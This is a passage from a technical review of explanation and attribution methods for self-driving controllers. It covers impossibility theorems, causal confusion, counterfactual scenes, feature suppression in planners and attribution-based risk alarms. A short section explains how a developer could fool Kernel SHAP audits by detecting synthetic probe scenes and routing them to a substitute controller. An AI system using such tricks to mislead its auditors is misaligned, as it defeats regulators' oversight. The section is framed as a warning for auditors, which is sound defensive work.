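To delete part of an image, the software has to paint or blur over it, and the network may never have seen anything like the result. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that a network's behaviour may not be well defined on such images. A large change in the output can then come from the painted or blurred patch itself and have little to do with what it covers.

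Steering adds a problem that classifiers don't have, because deletions can change the command in opposite directions and cancel out. In the earlier example, two lane markings each push the steering 5 degrees, one to the left and one to the right. Deleting the left marking changes the command from 0 to 5 degrees left, and then deleting the right marking too brings it back to 0, so the area under the deletion curve means very little. An engineer has to measure the size of the change from the original command at each step, and even then the curve can fall again as more of the image is deleted.

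### Disagreement and manipulation

Two respectable methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, can also give different scores for the same scene and baseline. In the table at the start of this section, their scores differ by less than 0.2. They differed far more when the car ahead was 100 m away, and only integrated gradients gave every input a score of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar published example by Sundararajan and Najmi, who pointed out that it isn't clear which method is correct. There may be no correct answer until somebody states what the scores are for. In the 100 m scene, the zeros correctly show that no small change would make the car brake, and the Shapley values correctly show what kept it from braking.

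Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, as two groups cited by Adebayo and colleagues had shown by 2018. Kernel SHAP is vulnerable to a particularly simple trick because it runs the controller on patched-together scenes that never occur in the recordings. A developer could add a component that recognises such scenes and passes them to a harmless substitute controller. The car would drive as before because the substitute never runs in real traffic, but many of the runs used to compute the scores would use the substitute.

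Averaging only over states that occur in the recordings closes this loophole, though it also gives credit to inputs that the controller doesn't use. Engineers debugging their own network have little reason to worry about such tricks, but a regulator who receives attribution maps from a manufacturer has more reason to, and should want to run the controller on scenes that the regulator chooses.

### Impossibility theorems

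Three controllers have the gap as their only input, and all of them brake at 3 m/s² when the gap is 20 m and don't brake when it is 50 m. Near 20 m, the first brakes harder as the gap shrinks, the second doesn't respond to small changes, and the third brakes more gently as the gap shrinks, which is dangerous. With a baseline of 50 m, any attribution method whose scores sum to the change in output must give the gap a score of 3 for all three controllers, so nobody can identify the dangerous one from that score.

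Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The scores must sum to the change in output, and when a network is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input must get the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Suppose an engineer uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to one input near the current scene, for example that it rises or that it falls. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all networks that fit the second hypothesis, that the engineer decides for it. Specificity is the corresponding probability for the first. The theorem states that

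specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than deciding by coin toss. The proof constructs two networks that behave differently near the scene, in exactly the way the engineer wants to test, and bends them further away so that their scores match.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the class of networks is flexible enough to include such bends, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they don't depend on the network's behaviour far from the input, and they can be used to answer the question for sufficiently small changes.

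Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond these worst-case networks, which training may never produce. They prove that the sign of the score is wrong for between a quarter and a half of a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at telling whether raising an input would raise the output and at telling whether the output was sensitive to that input. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

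The image result is weaker evidence about driving than it looks, because the team treated every pixel as a separate input and none of the networks controlled anything. A single pixel seldom matters much, and engineers usually care about patches or whole objects. But the theorem also applies to patches, and it rules out the common inference that a controller is insensitive to any input with a score of zero.

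Other researchers trace the problem to correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated inputs, and that scoring inputs in groups can avoid the failure. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core argument requires only that equally good networks can rely on the same inputs to different degrees. In car-following data, for example, the brake light and the closing speed usually go together, so one training run may produce a controller that relies mainly on the light, and another run may produce one that relies mainly on the speed. A stable ranking would be the same for both controllers, so it would be unfaithful to at least one of them. The proof has been checked by computer,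 which guards against errors in the logic but can't show that the assumptions fit a particular vehicle.

### From a highlighted region to a claim about behaviour

Even when an attribution map is faithful, someone has to interpret it. Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers used such maps to explain policies trained by reinforcement learning. Of 90 papers, 11 made a total of 46 claims about behaviour based on the maps. Only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

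The team then tested three such claims about policies that play Atari games, using versions of the games in which they could move objects and change values. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. When a tunnel opens through the wall, the map highlights it, and a popular explanation is that the policy has learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways and mirrored the scene. If the explanation were right, the map should have highlighted the tunnel wherever it was, but the highlighting grew weaker or stronger depending on the tunnel's position.

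In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. The team froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The policy played worse after each change, to different degrees, but the map highlighted the score about as brightly as before. So the policy did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but the map did not show how, or when the dependence would do harm.

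The third claim was that the policy attends more to enemies as they approach. In recorded play, brightness rose somewhat as one of the five enemies got closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between brightness and distance. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.028, so something else in the game had produced most of the pattern.

The results come from two old games and one type of policy, so they can't be used to estimate how often such explanations fail in vehicles. They also don't show that the maps were unfaithful. In Breakout, the map may have accurately reflected a policy that had never learned a general concept of a tunnel, in which case the mistake was in how people interpreted it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by intervention. For example, when a map highlights a pedestrian, the claim that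 the car has recognised the pedestrian is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a steering network with an attention layer, which learns to weight some parts of the image more heavily than others. The attention map highlights the heavily weighted regions, but some of them had no real influence on the steering. Kim and Canny therefore added a filter that hides highlighted regions, checks the effect on the output, and removes from the map those that make no difference.

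The filtered map is a clear improvement on a raw attention map, but a filter can only remove regions, so it can't restore one that the attention layer missed. If the network can steer by either lane marking, a filter that hides regions one at a time would also remove both markings from the map, because the network can still steer when only one is hidden.

### Direct and causal influence

Some disagreements arise because inputs affect one another in the physical world. When the car ahead brakes, its brake light comes on and the closing speed rises. In the recordings discussed earlier, the light and the closing speed always go together and the average command is 3, so the scores for the standard scene sum to 3. A causal calculation adds a third defensible way to divide that total.

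| Treatment of an unknown input | Brake light | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in independently (marginal) | 2 | 1 |
| Averaged over matching scenes (conditional) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Allowed to respond to the known input (causal) | 2.5 | 0.5 |

For the causal scores, assume that the lit brake light, which stands for the braking of the car ahead, causes the closing speed. Setting the light to "on" then also sets the closing speed to 10, and the command is 6. Setting the closing speed to 10 leaves the light on in half the scenes, as before, and the average command is 4. So the brake light gets (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and the closing speed gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Unlike the marginal scores, the causal scores also credit the light with its effect on the command through the closing speed.

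*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared the two methods on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The policy has eight inputs, including the joint angles, which determine where the gripper is, and the gripper's horizontal and vertical distance from the lever. Kernel SHAP, the marginal method, gave more weight to the two distances, which in one pulling movement made up over half the total for three of the four outputs. Causal SHAP mostly shifted this weight to the joint angles.

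Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores because they agree better with human intuition. Agreement with intuition is a weak test, since explanations are partly meant to reveal where intuition is wrong. Some of the causal scores were also odd. When the gripper grasped the lever, for example, the lever's own angle got the lowest score overall. To use the software, the team also had to declare that the joint angles affect the gripper opening, which they knew wasn't necessarily true. A correct causal order would be much harder to write down for traffic, where other drivers react to the car and to each other.

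### Actions and performance

An engineer can also go wrong by using an attribution that explains the network's action to judge how well the vehicle performs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that a policy's Shapley values explain its choice of action but can't show how much an input matters for the result. The follow-up paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), works through an example with a car that navigates by road signs.

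At the first junction, the sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. At the second, the sign shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the destination, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second.

Suppose the car guesses if it can't see the arrow. At the first junction, the arrow gets a score of 0.5 for the decision to turn right, because it raises the probability of that turn from 0.5 to 1. Its score for the return is 0, because the left turn leads to the destination by an equally long route. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Guessing would lower the expected return from 9 to 4, so the arrow's score for the return is 5. Its score for the action is the same at both junctions, so an engineer who had only the action scores would think the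 arrow equally important at both.

The example also shows how much an attribution depends on the way the calculation treats missing inputs. If it averages over matching states instead of letting the car guess, the arrow and the distance each get 0.25 for the first turn. The car never uses the distance, which gets credit only because 10 miles always comes with a right arrow on this route.

In a small simulated taxi task, Beechey and colleagues found that an input can make performance worse. Before pickup, a taxi that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive the wrong way. Applying Shapley values to the policy's own prediction of its return instead can miss inputs that determine its action. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always expects a draw, so every square gets a score of zero, including the two that force it to block.

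The argument is convincing and applies to any policy. The method for attributing performance is harder to use on a vehicle because it requires the expected return with each set of inputs hidden, which the 2023 study calculated exactly only for small games and grids. The method also measures performance by the reward that the engineers wrote down. If that reward leaves out near misses, an input that helps the vehicle avoid them can get a score of zero.

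### How defenders of attribution reply

One reply to the baseline problem is to choose a baseline that suits the question and state it. This works well when there is a natural alternative. For the question "Why did the car brake, compared with the same scene without the cyclist?", the baseline can be an image with the cyclist edited out. For "What does this network look at?", no baseline is obviously right. Stating the one used tells readers what comparison was made, but the answer is still incomplete.

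Defenders of attribution also recommend using several methods and trusting the results they agree on. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share assumptions. With the 20 m baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign the gap a score of zero, even though the controller responds to it. Disagreement is often more useful because it shows that a threshold or a correlation between inputs affects the scores, and that the engineer needs to ask a more precise question.

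I think most engineers would accept that the best reply is to measure an attribution method's faithfulness for each network and task instead of relying on the method's general reputation.

 Bilodeau and colleagues go a step further and suggest asking the network directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to an input, run the network on many values of that input and see whether the output moves. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, n random trials within a distance δ detect a change of size ε with a probability of at least

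1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and for ten pixels Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. Direct testing is therefore practical for a few suspected cues, but not for searching a whole camera image for unknown ones.

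## How can engineers find out that a controller uses the wrong cues?

An engineer has to suspect a cue before testing it directly. The cues most worth suspecting are shortcuts, which predict the right action in the training data but are not the reason for it. A controller that relies on a shortcut can still be highly accurate on recorded drives, because the shortcut usually works in those recordings too.

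### Causal confusion

Controllers that learn by copying a human driver are especially prone to shortcuts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why with a thought experiment. Two networks learn to brake from the same recordings. Network A receives images of the view through the windscreen and of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause, a mistake known as causal confusion.

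Training on the recordings barely penalizes A for relying on the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes during 50 consecutive frames, and the light in each frame shows what the driver did just before. A network that brakes whenever the light is on is right in 99.8% of the frames. It is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. On the road, however, the network's own braking controls the light. The light starts off, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

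Anything else that reveals the driver's previous action can have the same effect, such as several frames of video or a record of the car's recent positions. De Haan and colleagues measured the effect in five simpler tasks, though they didn't run the dashboard experiment itself. The tasks were driving a car up a hill in simulation, controlling a hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations and showed one of them the expert's previous action. In the games, this was a small number in a corner of the screen. The network with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match the other or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than the other network but played worse.

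Wang and colleagues tested two driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that only one received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

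The network with less information did better on all three driving measures, though the collision figures varied so widely that their exact ratio means little. The most likely explanation is that the other network was copying its past motion, but the comparison doesn't prove this. Leaving out the past altogether has a serious drawback, because a single image doesn't show how fast another car is approaching.

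De Haan and colleagues propose finding the right inputs by experiment. Each of n inputs may or may not cause the expert's actions, so there are 2ⁿ possible selections of inputs. They train one network to work with any selection by hiding inputs at random and indicating in its input which ones are hidden. The network then performs the task many times with different selections, and a regression estimates how much each input raises or lowers the total reward. Later runs favour the inputs that seem to help. In the hill and hopping tasks, the method identified the true causes after a few tens of runs.

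The method requires inputs that each stand for one thing. When the researchers mixed several quantities into each input of the hill task, the results got worse. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to separate each screen image into 30 or 50 factors. Engineers would have to run this search in a simulator, because some selections produce a car that doesn't brake.

Later methods often assume more about the misleading cue and search less. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the cue is the previous action, and needs only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to work out which observations to hide, and tests this on two small simulated tasks. A method called OREO splits images into object-like parts and randomly hides some during training,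 which makes the network less likely to depend on any single part. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to guide what the network attends to, and combining the two methods works better than OREO alone. Gaze is a sensible but incomplete guide, since drivers also react to things in their peripheral vision.

Training on rewards instead of demonstrations doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the reward was learned from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The learned rewards showed causal confusion even when there were many such choices.

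### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Causal questions can be about association, intervention or counterfactuals, which *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) links to observing, intervening and imagining, respectively. For the braking controller, each kind of question has a different answer. The controller's brake-light input comes from the car ahead, not from the dashboard light in the thought experiment.

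- **Association:** How hard does the controller brake when the brake light ahead is lit? In the recordings used earlier, it commands 6 m/s² when the light is on and 0 when it is off. But the closing speed always changes together with the light, so the light may not account for the whole difference.
- **Intervention:** What happens if an engineer switches the light off and changes nothing else? The command falls from 6 to 2 m/s², so the light accounts for 4.
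- **Counterfactual:** Would the controller have braked in this scene if the car ahead had not? Without that braking, the closing speed would have been zero too, and the command would have been 0.

Answering the counterfactual question requires a model of how the traffic would have developed, which is much harder to obtain than a copy of the network. A narrower counterfactual question is what the network would have commanded at that moment with the light input off. The answer is 2 m/s², the same as in the intervention, because this network always returns the same output for the same inputs.

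Attribution can raise a suspicion, which an intervention can then test. With the 20 m baseline, attribution assigned 4 of the 6 m/s² to the brake light, which suggests that the controller brakes mainly for brake lights and much less for cars it is about to hit. With the light off, the controller commands only 2 m/s². That is too little behind a car with a broken brake light, because losing 10 m/s of closing speed within 20 m takes a steady deceleration of 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², even if the car ahead holds its speed. Another worry is that the controller commands 4 m/s² with the light on, no closing speed and the same gap, although the driver ahead may only be resting a foot on the pedal.

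Both tests show how much the controller depends on the brake light. Human drivers use brake lights too, so this dependence is not wrong in itself, and an engineer has to decide whether it is too strong.

### Removing sensors and editing images

The simplest intervention on a real planner is to remove a sensor. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, did this with iPAD, an end-to-end planner that repeatedly refines a set of proposed paths. Removing the rear camera didn't change the internal features they were monitoring. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's prediction back to that camera, so the planner apparently didn't use it. Someone who knew only which sensors the car had would have assumed that the planner could use the rear view before changing lanes.

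Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the same may be true of other planners trained on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The training data apparently did not require iPAD to use the rear view. They suggest leaving the rear camera out or changing the training so that the planner has to use it.

Engineers can test a smaller cue by adding it to images or removing it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) score image classifiers this way in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the cue to images that lack it and that the network doesn't already assign to the label associated with it, then count how often the network switches to that label. They treat a network as dependent on the cue if it switches in more than 85% of cases, and as not dependent on it if it switches in fewer than 10%.

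An engineer could adapt this to a vehicle by adding lit brake lights to images in which the controller doesn't brake, and counting how often it starts to. As a control, the engineer could add a similar red patch to a wall or a parked lorry, because the controller might react to any unusual edit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the reverse approach, a method by Li and colleagues that removes objects from a scene to find which ones made the vehicle stop.

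### Generated counterfactual scenes

With edits like these, the engineer chooses a change and observes the output. With counterfactual explanation methods, the engineer chooses a different output, such as "go" instead of "stop", and software searches for a similar scene that produces it.

For the braking controller, an engineer might ask what would have reduced the command from 6 to 2 m/s². The command would have dropped that far if the brake light had been off, if the gap had been 60 m, or if the car ahead had been pulling away at 10 m/s. All three answers are correct, and the software's method of comparing a change in the brake light with 40 m of added gap determines which is closest to the original scene. A single counterfactual therefore shows one way to change the decision, and there may be others that matter more.

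For camera images, the software needs a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* describes two methods that use one. STEEX changes the appearance of things in the scene but keeps the layout, so it could change the colour of a traffic light but not move a car. OCTET works with individual objects and can also change their positions.

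A successor, *SAFE* (2023), uses an attribution map to guide the changes. It criticises the two earlier methods for relying on user-selected features, which can produce a scene far from the point where the decision flips. It also reports improvements of 53% and 55% on two measures of image quality over the figures in the STEEX and OCTET papers. Better images make an explanation easier to read, but they don't show that the explanation has found the cue the network normally uses.

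The generative model limits all of these methods. If its training pictures never showed a stationary car with its brake lights off, it may be unable to draw one. It may also change several things at once, such as moving a car further away whenever it turns off the brake lights. The engineer then can't tell which change altered the controller's decision without making each change separately.

### Suppressing features inside a planner

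Engineers can also change the values a network computes from its inputs. Motzkus and Bernhard did this mainly with GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths and chooses the best. GTRS has separate outputs for parts of the score, such as progress, collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights.

Just before these outputs, the planner represents each candidate path in its surroundings as a list of numbers, x. A single number in such a list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that breaks x down into features that are easier to interpret:

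x ≈ Dz

Here z holds the strength of each feature, and each column of D is the pattern that one feature adds to x. The autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make Dz as close to x as possible, while the planner's weights stay fixed. Motzkus and Bernhard chose a version with 256 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once.

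To find out what a feature stands for, Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes that activated it most and at attribution maps for that feature alone. Several features responded to a car ahead, and their responses varied with its distance, type and colour. Naming features this way takes judgement, and they say that a complete dictionary is generally not possible. They also warn that the maps can mislead, partly because the structure of GTRS produces high scores in the middle of the image whatever the feature represents.

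They measured the influence of feature i on output f by replacing the feature's strength zᵢ with its average over the dataset, z̄ᵢ, and calculating the mean size of the change:

influence = mean of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ = z̄ᵢ)|

The "car ahead" features influenced every part of the score. For paths likely to end in a collision, they influenced the collision outputs much more strongly, as one would hope. But one of them, feature 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that a car close ahead often means an intersection or a traffic light, so the planner has learned to treat a close car as a sign of one.

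That is a plausible shortcut. The intervention is good evidence that the feature affects the score, but weaker evidence that the effect is a mistake. A stopped car ahead prevents the car behind from running a red light, so some influence may be reasonable. The calculation also used only the ten scenes that activated each feature most. Adding a car ahead to scenes with and without traffic lights would be a more direct test.

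Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The table compares the planner's scores before and after this change, with the autoencoder in place both times. Higher scores are better.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
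| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Enough time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The gain came without retraining, and most parts of the score improved. The planner also became more cautious, choosing moderate paths in its own lane over faster, riskier ones, and its progress score fell by about a sixth. Whether this is better driving depends on how much progress matters, and a fixed formula sets its weight in the overall score.

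The improvement over the original planner is smaller than it appears in the table. GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, so the net gain is about 0.07. A larger autoencoder with 1,024 features scored 0.552 with nothing suppressed, so inserting one can by itself raise the score by almost 0.03. Suppressing three randomly chosen features would have been a useful comparison. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as better closed-loop behaviour, but in their introduction they class NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark.

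Feature 58 wasn't among the three suppressed features, so the experiment didn't test the traffic-light shortcut, and the traffic-light score hardly changed. The three were chosen for their influence on the outputs, without a clear account of what they represent. The experiment shows that suppressing features can improve a benchmark score, but not whether doing so removed a wrong cue.

### Grouping errors by likely cause

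Engineers often have thousands of images that a network got wrong, without knowing why. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, which sorts such images into groups with a likely common cause. HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score the units inside the network for every image. It then measures how much the scores differ between each pair of images and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and works out what they have in common.

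For a network that detects where a driver is looking, HUDD sorted 5,371 errors into 16 groups. At five images per group, the engineer has to look at 80 images, about 1.5% of the total. Most of the networks in the study monitor the driver rather than control the car, but engineers could use the procedure on steering errors too.

The images came from simulators, so Fahmy and colleagues could check HUDD's groups against known settings such as head angle and eye opening. They counted a group as explained if its images shared a setting likely to cause errors, such as a gaze on the boundary between two directions. The explained groups made up 87% of the total for gaze, 88% for head pose and 57% for drowsiness. The faces in the two unexplained head-pose groups had visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images and which an engineer is unlikely to have listed as a possible cause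 of errors.

HUDD also selects new images for retraining. Retraining on these images raised the accuracy of the head-pose network from 44% to 68%, but accuracy also rose above 66% with two simpler ways of choosing images. The groups are therefore mainly useful for understanding the errors.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which is unrelated to the counterfactual method of the same name and doesn't need access to the network's internals. It uses a separate network, trained on everyday photographs, to describe each image, then groups the images by those descriptions. SAFE matched HUDD on gaze, did slightly better on head pose, and typically explained all the drowsiness groups. In a test with 19 doctoral students, 89% of answers identified the common cause when the students saw five images and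 74% when they saw fifteen, a difference that could be due to chance. The students chose from a list of possible causes, which is easier than coming up with the cause themselves.

The same team's later paper, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), compares 99 variants of the two methods on six networks, including one that predicts steering angles. The team created errors with known causes, such as poor lighting or a misconfigured camera. With the best variants, on average 94% of the images in a group shared a cause, and the groups covered 97% of the causes. The top variant used general image descriptions and no attribution.

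Sorting errors by how the images look therefore seems to work better than sorting them by attribution inside the network. But a group shows only what the failed images have in common, and an engineer still has to change that feature and see whether the error disappears. Both methods also start from errors, so they cannot reveal a shortcut that works on all the test images. The dashboard light is a borderline case, because it causes one error at the start of each braking manoeuvre. A group made up entirely of such moments would give an engineer a strong hint.

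### Can people spot a shortcut they don't know about?

Attribution maps have exposed shortcuts before. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background. But people who present such examples already know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people also find a shortcut that nobody has told them about.

The researchers trained networks to recognise dog breeds, and some of the networks relied on a planted cue. They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

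Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the network's predictions. The first, SmoothGrad, is an attribution map averaged over noisy copies of the image. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly the output responds to a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The third shows the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
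|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation gave the networks with a shortcut a rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the networks. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected them, and TCAV can test for a cue only if someone has named it first.

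Adebayo and colleagues also compared attribution maps directly, using dog pictures and X-rays. When a known cue was visible, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, the maps highlighted it in networks that relied on it. But they also tended to highlight the tag in networks that ignored it, so an engineer could easily raise a false alarm. The maps didn't reliably reveal a blurred background as a cue, even to someone who knew about it.

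*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a common score for comparing kinds of explanation. A high score would mean that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but people could still overlook it, so a high score wouldn't contradict the experiment with participants.

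That experiment used pictures of dogs, and vehicle engineers would know their own system better than the participants knew the classifiers. But a street scene contains far more possible cues than a picture of a dog. Adebayo and colleagues advise checking attributions on images that contain the suspected cue. For a controller, engineers could list suspected cues in advance, such as its own previous command or a reflection of the dashboard in the windscreen. They could test each one in scenes where the cue is present but the action that usually goes with it would be wrong.

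## Can an explanation warn that a decision is bad?

Testing a cue by intervention works only if somebody has thought of the cue. An alarm that responds to unusual explanations wouldn't need the cues to be identified in advance. If a planner's attribution map or written reason looks different when the planner is about to make a mistake, software could flag the moment without knowing the cause.

### Three measurements of an attribution map

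Yang and colleagues tested this idea on three end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. They suspected that a planner is fragile if it relies on one small region or one camera, because anything that covers that region can change the path.

Their software makes a map by scoring image patches on how much each one improves sufficiency and necessity. It compares patches from all six cameras directly with one another. It first ranks groups of neighbouring patches, then ranks the patches within each group, with all earlier groups already in the set.

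Ranking groups of patches first, then the patches within each group, saves a lot of computation. Ranking 60 patches directly would take 1,830 trials, because the software would try 60 candidates, then 59, and so on. With ten groups of six patches, it needs only 265 trials, 55 for the groups and 210 for the patches inside them.

Three statistics summarise the finished map. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is one pixel's share of all the attribution in the six images. It is zero if one pixel has all the attribution and highest if every pixel has an equal share. Spatial variance is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each image. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the attribution is divided among the six cameras. It is 0 if their totals are equal and 5/6 if one camera has all of it. Yang and colleagues expected bad plans to have low entropy, low variance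 and a high Gini coefficient.

They ran the planners on 150 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and used two open-loop measures to identify bad plans. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. A collision means the planned path overlaps an object's recorded position at some point.

### What an AUROC of 0.77 means for an alarm

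Yang and colleagues combined the three statistics into one risk score and used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the score separated colliding paths from safe ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colliding path has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. For example, if two colliding paths score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the colliding path scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

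| Basis of the risk score | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.721 | 0.691 | 0.606 |
| Spatial variance | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Imbalance between cameras | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.602 |
| All three statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Layout of objects in the scene | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| All three statistics, from RISE maps | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |

The combined score reached about 0.77 for every planner and did equally well on scenes not used to fit it. Its rank correlation with path error was real but weak, at about 0.30 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

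Busy scenes are harder to drive in and may also produce unusual maps, so the score could just be detecting busy scenes. To check this, the team built comparison scores from the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their imbalance between cameras. These did much worse. A second check with ten more scene measurements is less convincing. For GenAD, the ten together reached an AUROC of only 0.477, although one of them, the car's own speed, reached 0.648 alone. A well-fitted combination shouldn't do worse than one of its parts, so this combined score was probably weaker than it could have been.

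For UniAD, the car's speed correlated more strongly with path error than attribution did (a rank correlation of 0.399 versus 0.299), and a speedometer reading takes no computation. Attribution still contributed some information, because adding it to all ten extra measurements, including speed, raised their combined correlation from 0.405 to 0.478. Speed predicted UniAD's collisions only about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.509.

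Maps from RISE, the random masking method, gave a weaker signal. RISE also did worse in deletion and insertion tests, so more faithful maps may give better warnings. Computing the same statistics from EAGLE's maps would be a good way to test this, because EAGLE did better than both methods in most of these tests.

Yang and colleagues measured how many of the samples with the worst path error an alarm would catch for a given number of warnings, which AUROC doesn't show. They flagged the samples with the highest risk scores in scenes held back from fitting. For every 1,000 samples, flagging 100 catches 40 to 42 of the 100 with the worst path error. That is about four times as many as random flagging would catch, but it misses more than half. Flagging 200 catches 61 to 64.

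Collisions are probably much rarer than one in ten, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 planned paths collide, and the risk scores of colliding and safe paths follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.77, an alarm that goes off for 10% of the safe paths would catch about 41 collisions and raise 990 false alarms. That is too many false alarms to use the score for braking. The score is more useful for choosing which recordings an engineer should look at first.

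The run time supports the same conclusion, because a map takes minutes to compute and the car would have driven the path long before it was ready. Yang and colleagues describe the method as a diagnostic aid and warn against treating the AUROC as a safety certificate.

### An alarm that works while the car is driving

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built a faster alarm, ThirdEye, and tested it in closed loop in a driving simulator. It monitors networks that steer from camera images, like NVIDIA's 2016 network, by computing a SmoothGrad attribution map for each image. Stocco and colleagues call these attention maps, but they don't come from an attention layer.

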